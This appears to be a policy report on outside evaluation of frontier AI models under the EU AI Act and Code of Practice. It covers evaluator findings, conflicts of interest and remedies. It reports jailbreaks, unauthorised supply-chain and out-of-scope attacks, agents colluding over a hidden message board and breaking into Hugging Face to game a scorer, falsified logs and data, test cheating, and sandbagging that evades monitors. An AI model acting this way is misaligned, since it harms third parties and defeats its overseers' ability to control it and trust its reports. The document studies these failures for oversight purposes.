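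- Outsiders now only have to test the model. In the third draft they had to assess the systemic risk, with tests as one part of that.
- The exemption for similarly safe models now tolerates minor increases in capabilities.
- The cut-off date for using an older model as the point of comparison without a full assessment moved from 2 May to 10 July 2025. The earlier date would have excluded Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus, released on 22 May.
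- The same exemption now also applies to access after release.

Other changes made the requirements stricter. They removed the grace period and the separate exemption for safely derived models, extended the example of a sufficient search for evaluators from two weeks to 20 business days, and gave testers access to the model's chain of thought after release.

Samwald and colleagues also moved the requirement, which was a separate commitment in the second and third drafts. In the final text, the part that applies before release is in an appendix on the quality of model evaluations. This strengthens the Code legally because outside testing now looks less like a new duty and more like one feature of a good evaluation, which the Act already requires.

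Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models, sector's major players* reported in July 2025 that CCIA Europe still considered the final Code disproportionate. The complaint that the drafters exceeded the Act was stronger against the first draft than against the final text, because the first draft stated no exemptions and included a possible role for the AI Office.

### What a court would have to decide

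A company probably could not ask the EU's courts to annul the Code, because the Code has no binding legal effect. A case is more likely to arise if the Commission fines a developer for infringing Article 55(1) and the developer challenges the decision.

Suppose the fictional company Halden never signed the Code and released Halden 2, its model with much greater hacking skills, after internal tests only. In one scenario, Halden's engineers tested the model without its safeguards, spent weeks trying to break the filters and documented everything. The AI Office's only objection is that no outsider took part. In another scenario, the engineers tested only the public version of the model and assumed the filters would hold.

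The Commission should win the second case, because the assessment was poor whoever carried it out. The lack of an outside evaluator would only help explain why nobody noticed. The first case is harder, because the court would have to decide whether Article 55(1) can ever require an outside evaluation, whether "as appropriate" leaves that judgement to the developer or lets the AI Office overrule it, and what the Commission must prove. The Commission could argue that an assessment of such a dangerous capability is inadequate without an independent check, since a developer cannot reliably detect its own blind spots. Halden would reply that the Commission was fining it for ignoring a voluntary code.

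Halden has the better argument if the Commission objects only that no outsider took part in the testing. The article does not mention outside testers, the recital allows internal testing in at least some cases, and legislators dropped a proposal for compulsory external red-teaming. The Commission would have a stronger case if it identified something specific that Halden's staff could not assess properly, such as a risk that requires classified knowledge or a result that depended heavily on how they chose to score it.

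The AI Office's position is much stronger with signatories, because Article 56 is broad enough to cover outside testing and each company agreed to it. The drafters could probably even remove the exemption for similarly safe models in a later version of the Code, provided that the result was still proportionate and companies were willing to sign it. Legislators would almost certainly have to amend Article 55 to require outside testing of every leading model, including those of companies that refuse to sign.

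## What outside testing has found that developers had not

The case for mandatory outside testing depends largely on what it adds to a developer's own work. Outsiders might find flaws in a model, but it is harder to prove that the developer had missed them, because developers don't have to publish what they already knew. The findings might also change the developer's decision about the release.

There is plenty of public evidence from 2025 and 2026 that outsiders find flaws, and fairly good evidence that developers had missed some of them. There is much less evidence that outsiders' findings change release decisions. Most of the detailed cases involve OpenAI, which names more of its outside testers than its competitors do.

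### A summer of tests on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5

In May 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. The testing continued through the July release of ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for the user, and the August release of GPT-5. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), AISI had access to helpful-only models, unreleased versions of the safeguards and the company's internal rules on biological misuse. It could also read the chain of thought of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI switched off some protections so that AISI could test others separately. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that both OpenAI and Anthropic gave the institute in-depth access.

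AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded by fixing the product, changing how it enforced its policies and retraining some of its filters. AISI thought the safeguards were substantially stronger by the end.

These reports are weaker evidence that OpenAI had missed something. AISI was partly testing unfinished prototypes, and OpenAI's staff might have found some of the flaws later. OpenAI also ran more than 5,000 hours of other tests on its biological safeguards. AISI had help that a criminal would not have, and some of the flaws would have been very difficult to find without it.

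AISI's American counterpart, CAISI, produced clearer evidence of missed flaws. It had early access to ChatGPT Agent and later tested the released product, where it found two previously unknown vulnerabilities that OpenAI had evidently missed before release. They could have let a skilled attacker take over the computers the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites. CAISI's demonstration attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

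CAISI nearly dismissed the vulnerabilities too, because its experts first thought that attackers could not exploit them. They changed their minds only after further analysis, so a shorter test might have ended with a favourable report. The vulnerabilities were in the finished product, so a test of the model alone, which is all the Code of Practice requires, might not have revealed them.

FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, found much less in the same product, with only three partial vulnerabilities after 40 hours of testing, according to VentureBeat. It still criticised the design because OpenAI relied heavily on monitoring the agent while it reasoned and used tools. An attacker who defeated that monitoring might face few other safeguards.

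### Jailbreaks found within hours

In April 2026, AISI's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which is a way round the model's safeguards that works on many different dangerous requests. The Decoder reports that it worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had given them to try. OpenAI updated its safeguards several times in response, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version.

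OpenAI released the model anyway. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), OpenAI said its own campaigns with outside testers had confirmed that the final version blocked every serious cyber jailbreak they had verified. That may well be true, but AISI could not confirm it. In AISI's tests, the model also completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours.

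OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the test report published with the model in July, describes more than 700,000 hours of automated searching for universal jailbreaks before release, which would take a single specialised chip about 80 years. According to the security vendor Penligent, AISI still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the ones AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

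The jailbreaks AISI found in OpenAI's models are the best evidence that outsiders find flaws a well-funded developer misses. OpenAI had strong reasons to find them itself and spent heavily on the search. The results also show the limits of fixing individual flaws, since OpenAI repaired each jailbreak AISI reported and AISI still found more in the next round.

The results of biology tests on the same model mostly matched the assessment of OpenAI, which was already treating GPT-5.6 as highly capable in biology and chemistry. In the *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, biologists at the non-profit SecureBio concluded that Sol, the largest version, gave experts meaningful help with work that could also serve harmful purposes, but still needed human input because its judgement was limited. Outside tests like these can make officials more confident in a developer's assessment even if they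 reveal no new danger.

### Five outside views of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At least five outside organisations tested it, and not all of them reached the same conclusions as the company.

AISI put Astra in simulations of difficult hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra attacked simulated targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%). Its actions included supply-chain attacks, which target software that other people's systems depend on. When AISI made it clearer that the internet was out of bounds, Astra attacked outside targets in only 2 of 500 runs.

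On 28 September, AISI reported that in its own simulations Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI had run a similar test and reported that Astra was better than the older GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. That test gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and planted an easier target nearby that they had no permission to attack. Sol attacked the planted target in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did.

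Both results can be correct, because the tests tempted the model in different ways. Astra often considered that AISI's environment might be a simulation, and it may have attacked only when it believed that it was in one. AISI was still investigating this when Astra came out. Even so, OpenAI's results alone suggested that Astra was safer than Sol in this respect, and AISI's results gave good reason to doubt that.

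Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with Astra and could read its chain of thought for two of them. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo said that low rates of misbehaviour were not strong evidence about the model either way, because the testing period was short and Astra often recognised that it was being tested. At the highest reasoning setting, its chain of thought showed this in about half of the samples.

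Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, found less cause for alarm than OpenAI did. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a 100% average success rate in simulated network attacks but no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI had concluded that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, and rated it "Critical", the highest risk level in its safety framework. OpenAI describes one in-house test in which the model found and used two previously unknown flaws. A regulator that relied on Irregular alone would have underestimated Astra.

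Gray Swan runs contests in which people try to hijack AI agents by hiding instructions in web pages or files. It tried 1,810 attacks from those contests on Astra. With up to 15 attempts per scenario, an attacker had an estimated 8.5% chance of success, down from 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's own automated tests also showed an improvement over Sol, with Astra resisting 99.79% of individual attacks. At that rate, 15 independent attempts would give an attacker about a 3% chance of success. Gray Swan's estimate is almost three times as high, perhaps because its contestants had come up with better attacks.

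SecureBio also tested Astra, but had to narrow its biology assessment for lack of time.

### Fixes before launch, but no cancelled launch

Outside findings led OpenAI to change its safeguards before it released GPT-5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, so users got better-protected models even if the launch dates did not move. CAISI's findings led to a fix only after release. AISI and Apollo's results on Astra appeared in the system card on the day the model came out.

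No company in these cases publicly canceled or postponed a launch because of what outsiders had found. Companies may have done so privately, since they have little reason to announce that an outsider found their model unsafe. The AI Office may know of such cases from signatories' Model Reports.

The most drastic response before Astra's release followed OpenAI's own assessment that the model might reach the company's Critical level for hacking. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Supporters of self-assessment can fairly cite this as evidence that developers sometimes act on worrying findings from their own staff. But the pause came soon after OpenAI's agents had broken into another company, so it is not typical of how developers behave.

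### What the Hugging Face inquiry established

That break-in, in July 2026, led to the best-documented case of outsiders investigating a company's models after something had gone wrong. Two staff members of METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through a message board they were not supposed to have, and that about 700 of them joined the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Soares had described the intruder as a single agent.

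OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another during a hacking test. Many of them had an impossible task and were looking for a way to trick the automated scorer. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. In at least 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined, agents had falsified the record of their own actions, though only in small trials.

The investigators' access affected what they could find. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit and provided about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. It later invited the investigators back twice and supplied a broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300 transcripts. They substantially revised their report as a result, and it would have been much less complete if they had published after the first two days.

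The inquiry was still far from a full audit. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on the seven questions together. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and it removed some details of how it had trained the main model. The inquiry did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, its plans to prevent another incident, or the agents' attack on OpenAI's own computers. The investigators had so much material that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although Sol had taken part in the attack. They found errors in its analysis and could not rule out that it had lied to them.

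OpenAI was investigating at the same time, and its report drew partly on the outsiders' work, so it is hard to tell which facts the outsiders found first. Their main contribution may have been to give the public an account that did not rely on OpenAI's word alone.

Outside testing before release would probably not have prevented the break-in. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out on 9 July, the day after the agents set up their message board. At release, OpenAI warned that Sol was more likely than its predecessor to go beyond what users wanted, though it rarely did so. OpenAI based this warning on tests of coding tasks, which are very different from a break-in by hundreds of cooperating agents.

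OpenAI later designed new tests based on what it had learned from the incident. In one, an agent came across a message board with instructions to misbehave. Sol followed them in 52% of runs and Astra in none. Testers can therefore learn from an incident after release what to look for in the next model.

### Other findings after release

Independent researchers can also study risks that developers neglect, and compare companies. Researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London tested how five chatbot models respond to people with delusional beliefs. Transformer reports that Grok and Gemini were more likely than ChatGPT and Claude to encourage the delusions, although the researchers did not test the newest models. Under the Code, a company might never ask an outsider to test for this problem, because it is not one of the four specified risks.

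In 2025, AISI found it could get round the safeguards of every system it tested, though the level of protection varied between companies, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025). In July 2026, AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found it less capable at hacking than the leading American models.

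Outside tests can go wrong. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking test in which AISI gave agents open internet access and disabled some of their safety filters. According to the technical paper on the incident, quoted by Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 19 cases across 122 attempts, sometimes against real people and organisations. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack. The attempts failed, and AISI knew of no harm.

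Anthropic had a similar problem with a private evaluator, Irregular. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own hacking tests and found three incidents in which its models had reached other organisations' live systems. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*, the company blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular that had left test systems connected to the internet. Requiring more outside tests of dangerous skills would create more opportunities for such accidents unless evaluators also had to secure their test systems.

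### How much access each company gave

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared the practices of eight developers with the Code's requirements, looking at one model from each.

| Developer and model | Outside testers | Longest access before release | Fullest access | Publication of results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | AISI, Apollo Research | Not stated | An early version of the model | By testers, after company review |
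| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Nine named organisations | Two to three weeks | Helpful-only or untreated model | By testers, with approval for pre-release results |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not named | Three to five weeks | Public model with safety filters off | In reports written by Google's own staff |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Not named | More than five weeks | Helpful-only or untreated model | By testers, after company review |
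| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | A Chinese government-linked academy | Not stated | Helpful-only or untreated model | By testers, freely after release |
| Meta, Llama 4; DeepSeek, R1; Alibaba, Qwen3-Max | None mentioned | None mentioned | None mentioned | None mentioned |

Outside testing differs greatly, even among companies that have signed the Code's safety chapter. OpenAI named the most testers, but its longest testing period was shorter than the 20 business days the Code gives as an example. xAI allowed more time but did not name its testers. Google's testers chose their own methods, but Google's staff judged how serious the results were.

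Some of this information, including everything on xAI and Z.ai, comes only from the companies' answers to a survey. The blanks for Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba do not prove that nobody outside those companies tested their models. The comparison is also a year old and predates Meta's White House pledge.

The Future of Life Institute compared how thoroughly eight companies tried to bring out their models' full abilities in tests. It found no information for five of them, including xAI and Z.ai. Without that information, nobody can judge whether xAI's and Z.ai's outside testers found anything that the companies' own staff had not.

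### Why a clean result is not proof of safety

The working paper *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways a test can mislead, whoever runs it. The result can be wrong even for the situation the test covers, for example because a small change in the wording of the questions changes the score. The result can also be correct for that situation but not hold outside the test. For example, Meta's test of whether Llama 3 would comply with harmful requests did not allow for users who removed the safeguards.

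Tests can understate or overstate how dangerous a model is. AISI found that raising the usual limits on computing power changed how capable a model appeared, so a test with a low limit may make a dangerous model look harmless. But Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* notes that AISI's simulated networks lack some defences that real ones have, such as staff who respond to an attack. A model that succeeds there might fail against a real company.

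Models can also distort the results. AISI found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations, so a high score does not always reflect the skill the test was meant to measure. OpenAI found that Astra, when told to do so, could deliberately underperform without its monitors detecting it. This makes a low score harder to trust, although it does not mean that Astra underperforms unprompted.

Even a long series of clean results leaves some risk. If a test finds no failures in *n* independent runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Apollo saw no falsified data in 20,000 runs in which it had told Astra that inaccurate data would cause harm, so the true rate could still be as high as about 0.015%, or 150 failures in a million similar tasks. This calculation assumes that Astra behaves the same way in real use, which Apollo had particular reason to doubt.

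Another limit is that the tests are narrow. AISI found no case of Astra sabotaging safety research, and an earlier AISI study of four models, including a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, found no confirmed case either, according to Nexairi Mentis. These results are somewhat reassuring about that kind of sabotage, but not about supply-chain attacks, which Astra carried out in AISI's other simulation.

### A fair comparison

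Published cases cannot show how often outside testing helps, because companies choose who tests their models and often influence what becomes public. OpenAI had the final say over which outside findings went into its GPT-5 system card. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. The published record may therefore understate what outsiders could find.

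The published record could also exaggerate how often outside testers find something, because a jailbreak found in six hours makes news while a test that finds nothing may never be published. The two biases work in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger.

A better comparison would require the developer to record its own findings before outsiders begin. Suppose the fictional company Halden finds 20 ways past the filters on its model Halden 2 and gives a sealed list of them to a neutral referee. An outside team then tests the same version without seeing the list and finds 10. If the referee finds 5 of those on Halden's list, the outsiders have added 5.

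The overlap also allows a rough estimate of how many flaws remain undiscovered. Halden's staff had found half of the flaws the outsiders found, so they probably found about half of all the flaws. That would make 40 in total, 15 of which neither team has found. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The method assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find, which is unlikely. Both teams will tend to find the easy ones, so the true total is probably higher.

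This would still not show that the testers had to be outsiders, because any new team given several more weeks might find more flaws. For some randomly chosen models, Halden would therefore give the same time, access and budget to a second team of employees who had not worked on the model. The referee would rate how serious each new flaw was and ask Halden's managers for their release decision before and after they saw the results. Several developers would have to take part, because no single company releases enough models to give a reliable answer.

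The case for requiring outside testing by law would be much stronger if the outsiders regularly found serious flaws that the second in-house team missed, or changed more decisions. If both teams did equally well, developers could find as many flaws by testing more themselves, and the case for outsiders would depend on whether officials and the public can trust a company to report what its own staff find.

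## Whether evaluators are qualified, independent and numerous enough

An outside test makes a company's results easier to believe only if the tester is competent and has little to gain from pleasing the company. There also have to be enough such testers, and the field is still small. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, an American non-profit that campaigns for independent checks on AI companies, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide.

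Most of the leading evaluators are outside the EU, according to a Commission action plan of July 2026. ECO's *Comissão Europeia vai criar estrutura para avaliar modelos de IA* (2026), a Portuguese news report, says the Commission considers it urgent to have some of this expertise in Europe. The Commission plans a tender for an EU evaluation body that would cover cybersecurity and start work in 2027.

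### More money than people

The best-known evaluators are now well funded. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that in August 2026 METR announced about $71 million in commitments from the previous six months. It received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024, although the comparison is loose because commitments can cover several years. Vals AI, a start-up that tests how well models do professional work, grew from 8 employees to about 30 during 2026 and raised $40 million. Epoch AI received $22.7 million from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving in October, up from $8.5 million in April 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*.

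Not all of this funding will pay for tests of systemic risk. Vals AI concentrates on law, finance and software development, though Inc. Russia reports that it also runs cybersecurity and biosecurity tests. Epoch AI studies AI progress in general.

Skilled staff are harder to find. METR has fewer than 50 full-time employees, and its chief executive, Beth Barnes, said in an interview that it is struggling to hire enough researchers despite the money it has raised (reported in Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*). One reason, Barnes wrote in an online post, is that METR has to outbid AI developers for staff. It needs people who could otherwise work for the developers because it has to judge safety arguments that depend on details of how a developer trained its model. Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* reports a pay gap in economics,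 where an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much as a typical American economics professor.

Evaluators are also short of computing power and test material. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), testers described sharing a single connection to a model with other organisations and quickly reaching its usage limits. Harder tests can be very expensive. EquiStamp, an evaluation company, received a request to build a hacking test based on serious, unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, said his team would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

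### Demand after the September pledges

In September 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to accept embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company for an extended period with access similar to an employee's. The White House accord followed on 29 September. Under the accord, each of the six companies needs an outside auditor to assess whether its internal controls work, and a board committee to consider the auditor's reports, according to KIOS's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

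Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December 2026 but to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place only by 31 January 2027. The auditors may therefore start work before the companies have settled the standards for the audit.

If the EU required outside testing, roughly 5 to 15 teams of evaluators might be enough. The Code's chairs expected that 5 to 15 companies would have to follow its safety chapter. If each company releases two models a year, and each model needs an outside test for each of the four specified risks, that makes 40 to 120 evaluations a year. A team that spends six weeks on each evaluation, including preparation and the report, can complete about eight a year.

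But OpenAI alone released GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra between April and September 2026. If each company released models at that rate, about six a year, the estimate would rise to between 15 and 45 teams. Biologists can't do the work of hackers, and several companies may need the same specialists in the same month. The existing organisations could probably supply enough teams for the lower estimate, but they would have to grow considerably to meet the higher one.

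Embedding evaluators at a developer takes even more people. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo Research is placing a team of six at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models could secretly work against the company's intentions. That is two person-years of work on one kind of risk at one developer.

### The AI Office's plan to score evaluators

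The Code requires evaluators to be qualified and independent, but the signatory is the first to judge whether a candidate meets those requirements. The AI Office wants to check those judgments more consistently. At an online workshop on 15 July 2026, it presented experts from 19 organisations with a proposal for scoring evaluators, and it published a report on the discussion on 21 October.

The scores would cover qualification and independence. The European Commission says the experts responded positively overall but also raised questions and concerns. Some wanted the AI Office to clarify the scoring. The AI Office replied at the workshop and in the report, and added that its views might change as the field develops.

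Scoring suits this field because few candidates are strong on every criterion. A virologist who once advised OpenAI may understand a biological risk better than anyone with no ties to the company, and the AI Office could use the virologist's findings while taking that connection into account. But a high score for expertise should not make up for a very low one for independence, because a company could then hire a brilliant evaluator who could not risk offending it. Requiring a minimum score on each criterion would prevent this.

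The AI Office has its own conflicts of interest to manage. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), published in June, sought experts who had evaluated these models or done influential work on the subject. Some people who commented on the criteria therefore probably work for organisations that the AI Office will score, which gives them a reason to favour criteria their employers already meet. The AI Office also pays METR for technical help with assessing loss-of-control risks. The contract provides only a small part of METR's income, but if the AI Office scored METR, it would be scoring its own contractor.

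The June call excluded the experts whom the Commission may appoint to evaluate a model. The AI Act has separate requirements for them, so an organisation could face different standards depending on whether a company or the Commission hires it.

A second workshop, on embedded evaluators, will take place in January 2027. The AI Office asks in the European Commission's *Call for participants* for the event, published on 27 November, whether public qualification tiers would be useful, who could grade the evaluators, and how to take account of work that confidentiality agreements keep secret. A system that counted only published work would undervalue people who have spent years testing unreleased models. The AI Office is also considering cooling-off periods, during which an evaluator could not move between a company and the team that assesses it.

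### How a company can influence its testers

Vals AI charges developers to test their models. Inc. Russia reports that co-founder Rayan Krishnan compares this to students paying to take the SAT, an American university entrance exam. But a testing company depends far more on each customer than the SAT's owner does on each student, because there are only a handful of leading developers and losing one could hurt the company badly.

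Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture raises a bigger concern because Anthropic pays for the evaluation and the two companies have had a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture helps other businesses adopt the models that its evaluators are supposed to criticise, a double role similar to that of Enron's auditor. Anthropic has admitted that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation. In a blog post quoted by CNBC, it said it was paying because the work was urgent and that it would prefer pooled or government money in the long term.

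An evaluator that refuses payment can still depend on the company for access. METR takes no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of the leading ones, but it uses large amounts of free computing on the companies' models. METR has disclosed that this free computing and its work on unreleased models give it an incentive to stay on cordial terms with the companies. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that evaluators have to stay on the companies' "good side". He thought this was largely why testing periods were short and access was limited. A company doesn't need to threaten an evaluator, because it can invite a different one next time.

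Some evaluators also have ties to AI companies through past or prospective jobs. The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that one member of METR's team assessing Anthropic was discussing a job at the company at the time. Another researcher had left OpenAI for METR before contributing to a report that evaluated OpenAI. Neither case shows that anyone changed a finding. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies during their careers. Koivula and Tlaie note that people who leave an AI company often hold shares they can't sell for some time. A tester in that position could lose money by publishing bad news about the company.

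The company can also restrict what the public learns. *Audit Cards* (2025) argues that even a technically rigorous evaluation can mislead people if the report on it is selective or obscure. OpenAI's agreements of 16 November 2026 with four embedded evaluators show what such restrictions look like in practice:

- Apollo Research will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may use what employees told it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.
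- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for success. METR had proposed a broader survey.
- Transluce, a non-profit research group, will spend six weeks reviewing the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. It may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers and publish some of what it learns.

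Apollo's terms are fairly good, because readers will at least find out where evidence is missing. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements as a first step, but he notes that none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. He also thinks the access is much less than Sam Altman promised in September.

Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed in October objected that the arrangement would let the company hide whatever it wanted. CNBC reports that two of them believe they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, employees who fear for their jobs will probably tell evaluators less, and a clause about redactions can't fix that.

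### What happened when Gujarat's factories stopped choosing their auditors

Economists have tested a remedy for this kind of conflict on environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required many polluting factories to have an outside audit, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 factories. About half, chosen at random, moved to a new system, and the rest kept the old one.

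The new system made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee.
3. Technicians repeated a random sample of the auditors' readings to see whether they were accurate.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limits. For airborne particles, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit, while the true figure was 59%. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report an illegal reading as legal. The factories responded by cutting their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations.

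The experiment is relevant to the Code of Practice because the Code also lets a company choose and pay its tester. It shows that such an arrangement can corrupt even a simple measurement. Gujarat's auditors needed different incentives to report the truth, not better instruments or more training.

The result applies only partly to AI. The researchers introduced the changes together, so a central fund might not work as well without the random assignment or the repeat readings. Pollution is also easier to check, because a technician can return to the same chimney, measure its emissions again and compare them with a legal limit. A second AI team could rerun part of a hacking test on the same version of a model, and the AI Office can already inspect the random samples in each Model Report. But two honest teams might still disagree about whether a model would give real help to a terrorist.

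The markets also differ in size. There were 473 factories, so an auditor had little reason to expect the same one again. If only five teams can test a model for biological risks, each will soon be back at the same company, even if the AI Office assigns them at random. Random assignment would still help, because the company could no longer exclude a team that had embarrassed it.

AI evaluators also appear to be much more honest than Gujarat's auditors were. AISI, CAISI and METR have all published findings that were presumably unwelcome to OpenAI, and there is no evidence that AI evaluators fabricate results on anything like the scale seen in Gujarat. Changing how companies select and pay evaluators would therefore probably improve accuracy less than it did there. It might do more to improve the scope of the tests and the time allowed for them, which companies now largely control.

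### Four remedies and their gaps

| Remedy | What it would fix | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled or public funding | An evaluator's need for a particular company's money | Access, if the company still decides whom to admit |
| Assignment by the regulator | The company's power to pick a friendly tester | The shortage of specialists to assign |
| Licensing or accreditation | Unqualified testers and hidden ownership ties | The company's freedom to pick the most lenient licensed tester |
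| Minimum conditions written by evaluators | Secret conflicts and one-sided contracts | Enforcement, since companies can ignore them |

Koivula and Tlaie propose a fund that would pool developers' money and assign assessors. An independent non-profit would run it, and assessors could report interference through a protected channel. They estimate that five large developers would provide $50 million to $250 million. The lower figure is less than the $71 million that METR alone attracted in six months, but the fund's income would be more predictable than donations.

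Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, provide the initial funding. This is a weakness in the plan because developers that contribute voluntarily can also stop contributing. A compulsory levy would protect assessors better.

Publicly funded evaluators face different conflicts of interest. ECO reports that the Commission wants its new evaluation body both to support the AI Office's supervision and to help companies meet their duties under the AI Act. The same people could advise a company on its tests and then tell the regulator whether those tests were adequate. Assigning the two tasks to separate teams would reduce this conflict.

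American legislators have focused on licensing. Fathom introduced a framework in 2025 under which the government would license independent verification organisations to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. Freedman told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators that rely on the companies for revenue might "start rubber-stamping stuff". A bipartisan bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act of July 2026, includes such organisations. In September, California's governor signed two laws, one creating a framework for these organisations and the other creating a state register of AI auditors.

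A licence shows that an evaluator met the requirements when it applied, but is weak evidence of how the evaluator will treat an important client a year later. Some notified bodies have failed badly even though they also need official authorisation. Penalties for bad work could make a licence more reliable. NTIA's *ecosystem requirements*, part of an American government report on AI accountability, records a proposal by the audit organisation ForHumanity to make auditors liable for "false assurance of compliance". Liability would give auditors a reason to be strict, but a small non-profit could probably not survive a large claim or afford the insurance.

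### The evaluators' own standard and its critic

The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group of evaluation organisations, set out its terms in an open letter on 18 September 2026. More than 100 people signed it in a personal capacity, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of several evaluators. According to the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), companies should:

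- use evaluators that they do not own or govern, that do no other significant business with them, and whose pay does not depend on their findings;
- bring in several evaluators with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree;
- allow evaluators to publish their methods, findings and evidence, with only time-limited redactions for reasons such as security or privacy;
- protect evaluators from retaliation, partly through funding that continues after an unfavourable report;
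- give evaluators the access that senior employees doing similar work would have.

Accenture's joint business with Anthropic appears to break the first condition. OpenAI's November agreements fall short of the last one.

The Forum also has a more detailed standard, AEF-1, which includes the guideline of 20 business days and a checklist for disclosing conflicts of interest. On 3 December 2026, Bak-Coleman criticised the standard's independence rules, arguing that they have gaps that ordinary conflict-of-interest policies closed long ago.

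AEF-1 includes a question on whether staff on an evaluation also work for the tested company or a direct competitor, but none on jobs they recently left, past consulting or pending offers. The scientific journal PNAS, by comparison, counts interests from the previous 48 months. AEF-1 also bars the tested company from controlling the evaluator, but does not expressly bar that company's competitors from doing so. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI. If Anthropic still owns its stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it but could keep assessing OpenAI. Bak-Coleman adds that AEF-1 allows an evaluator's donors to have undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and that it cannot stop a company from using future access as leverage.

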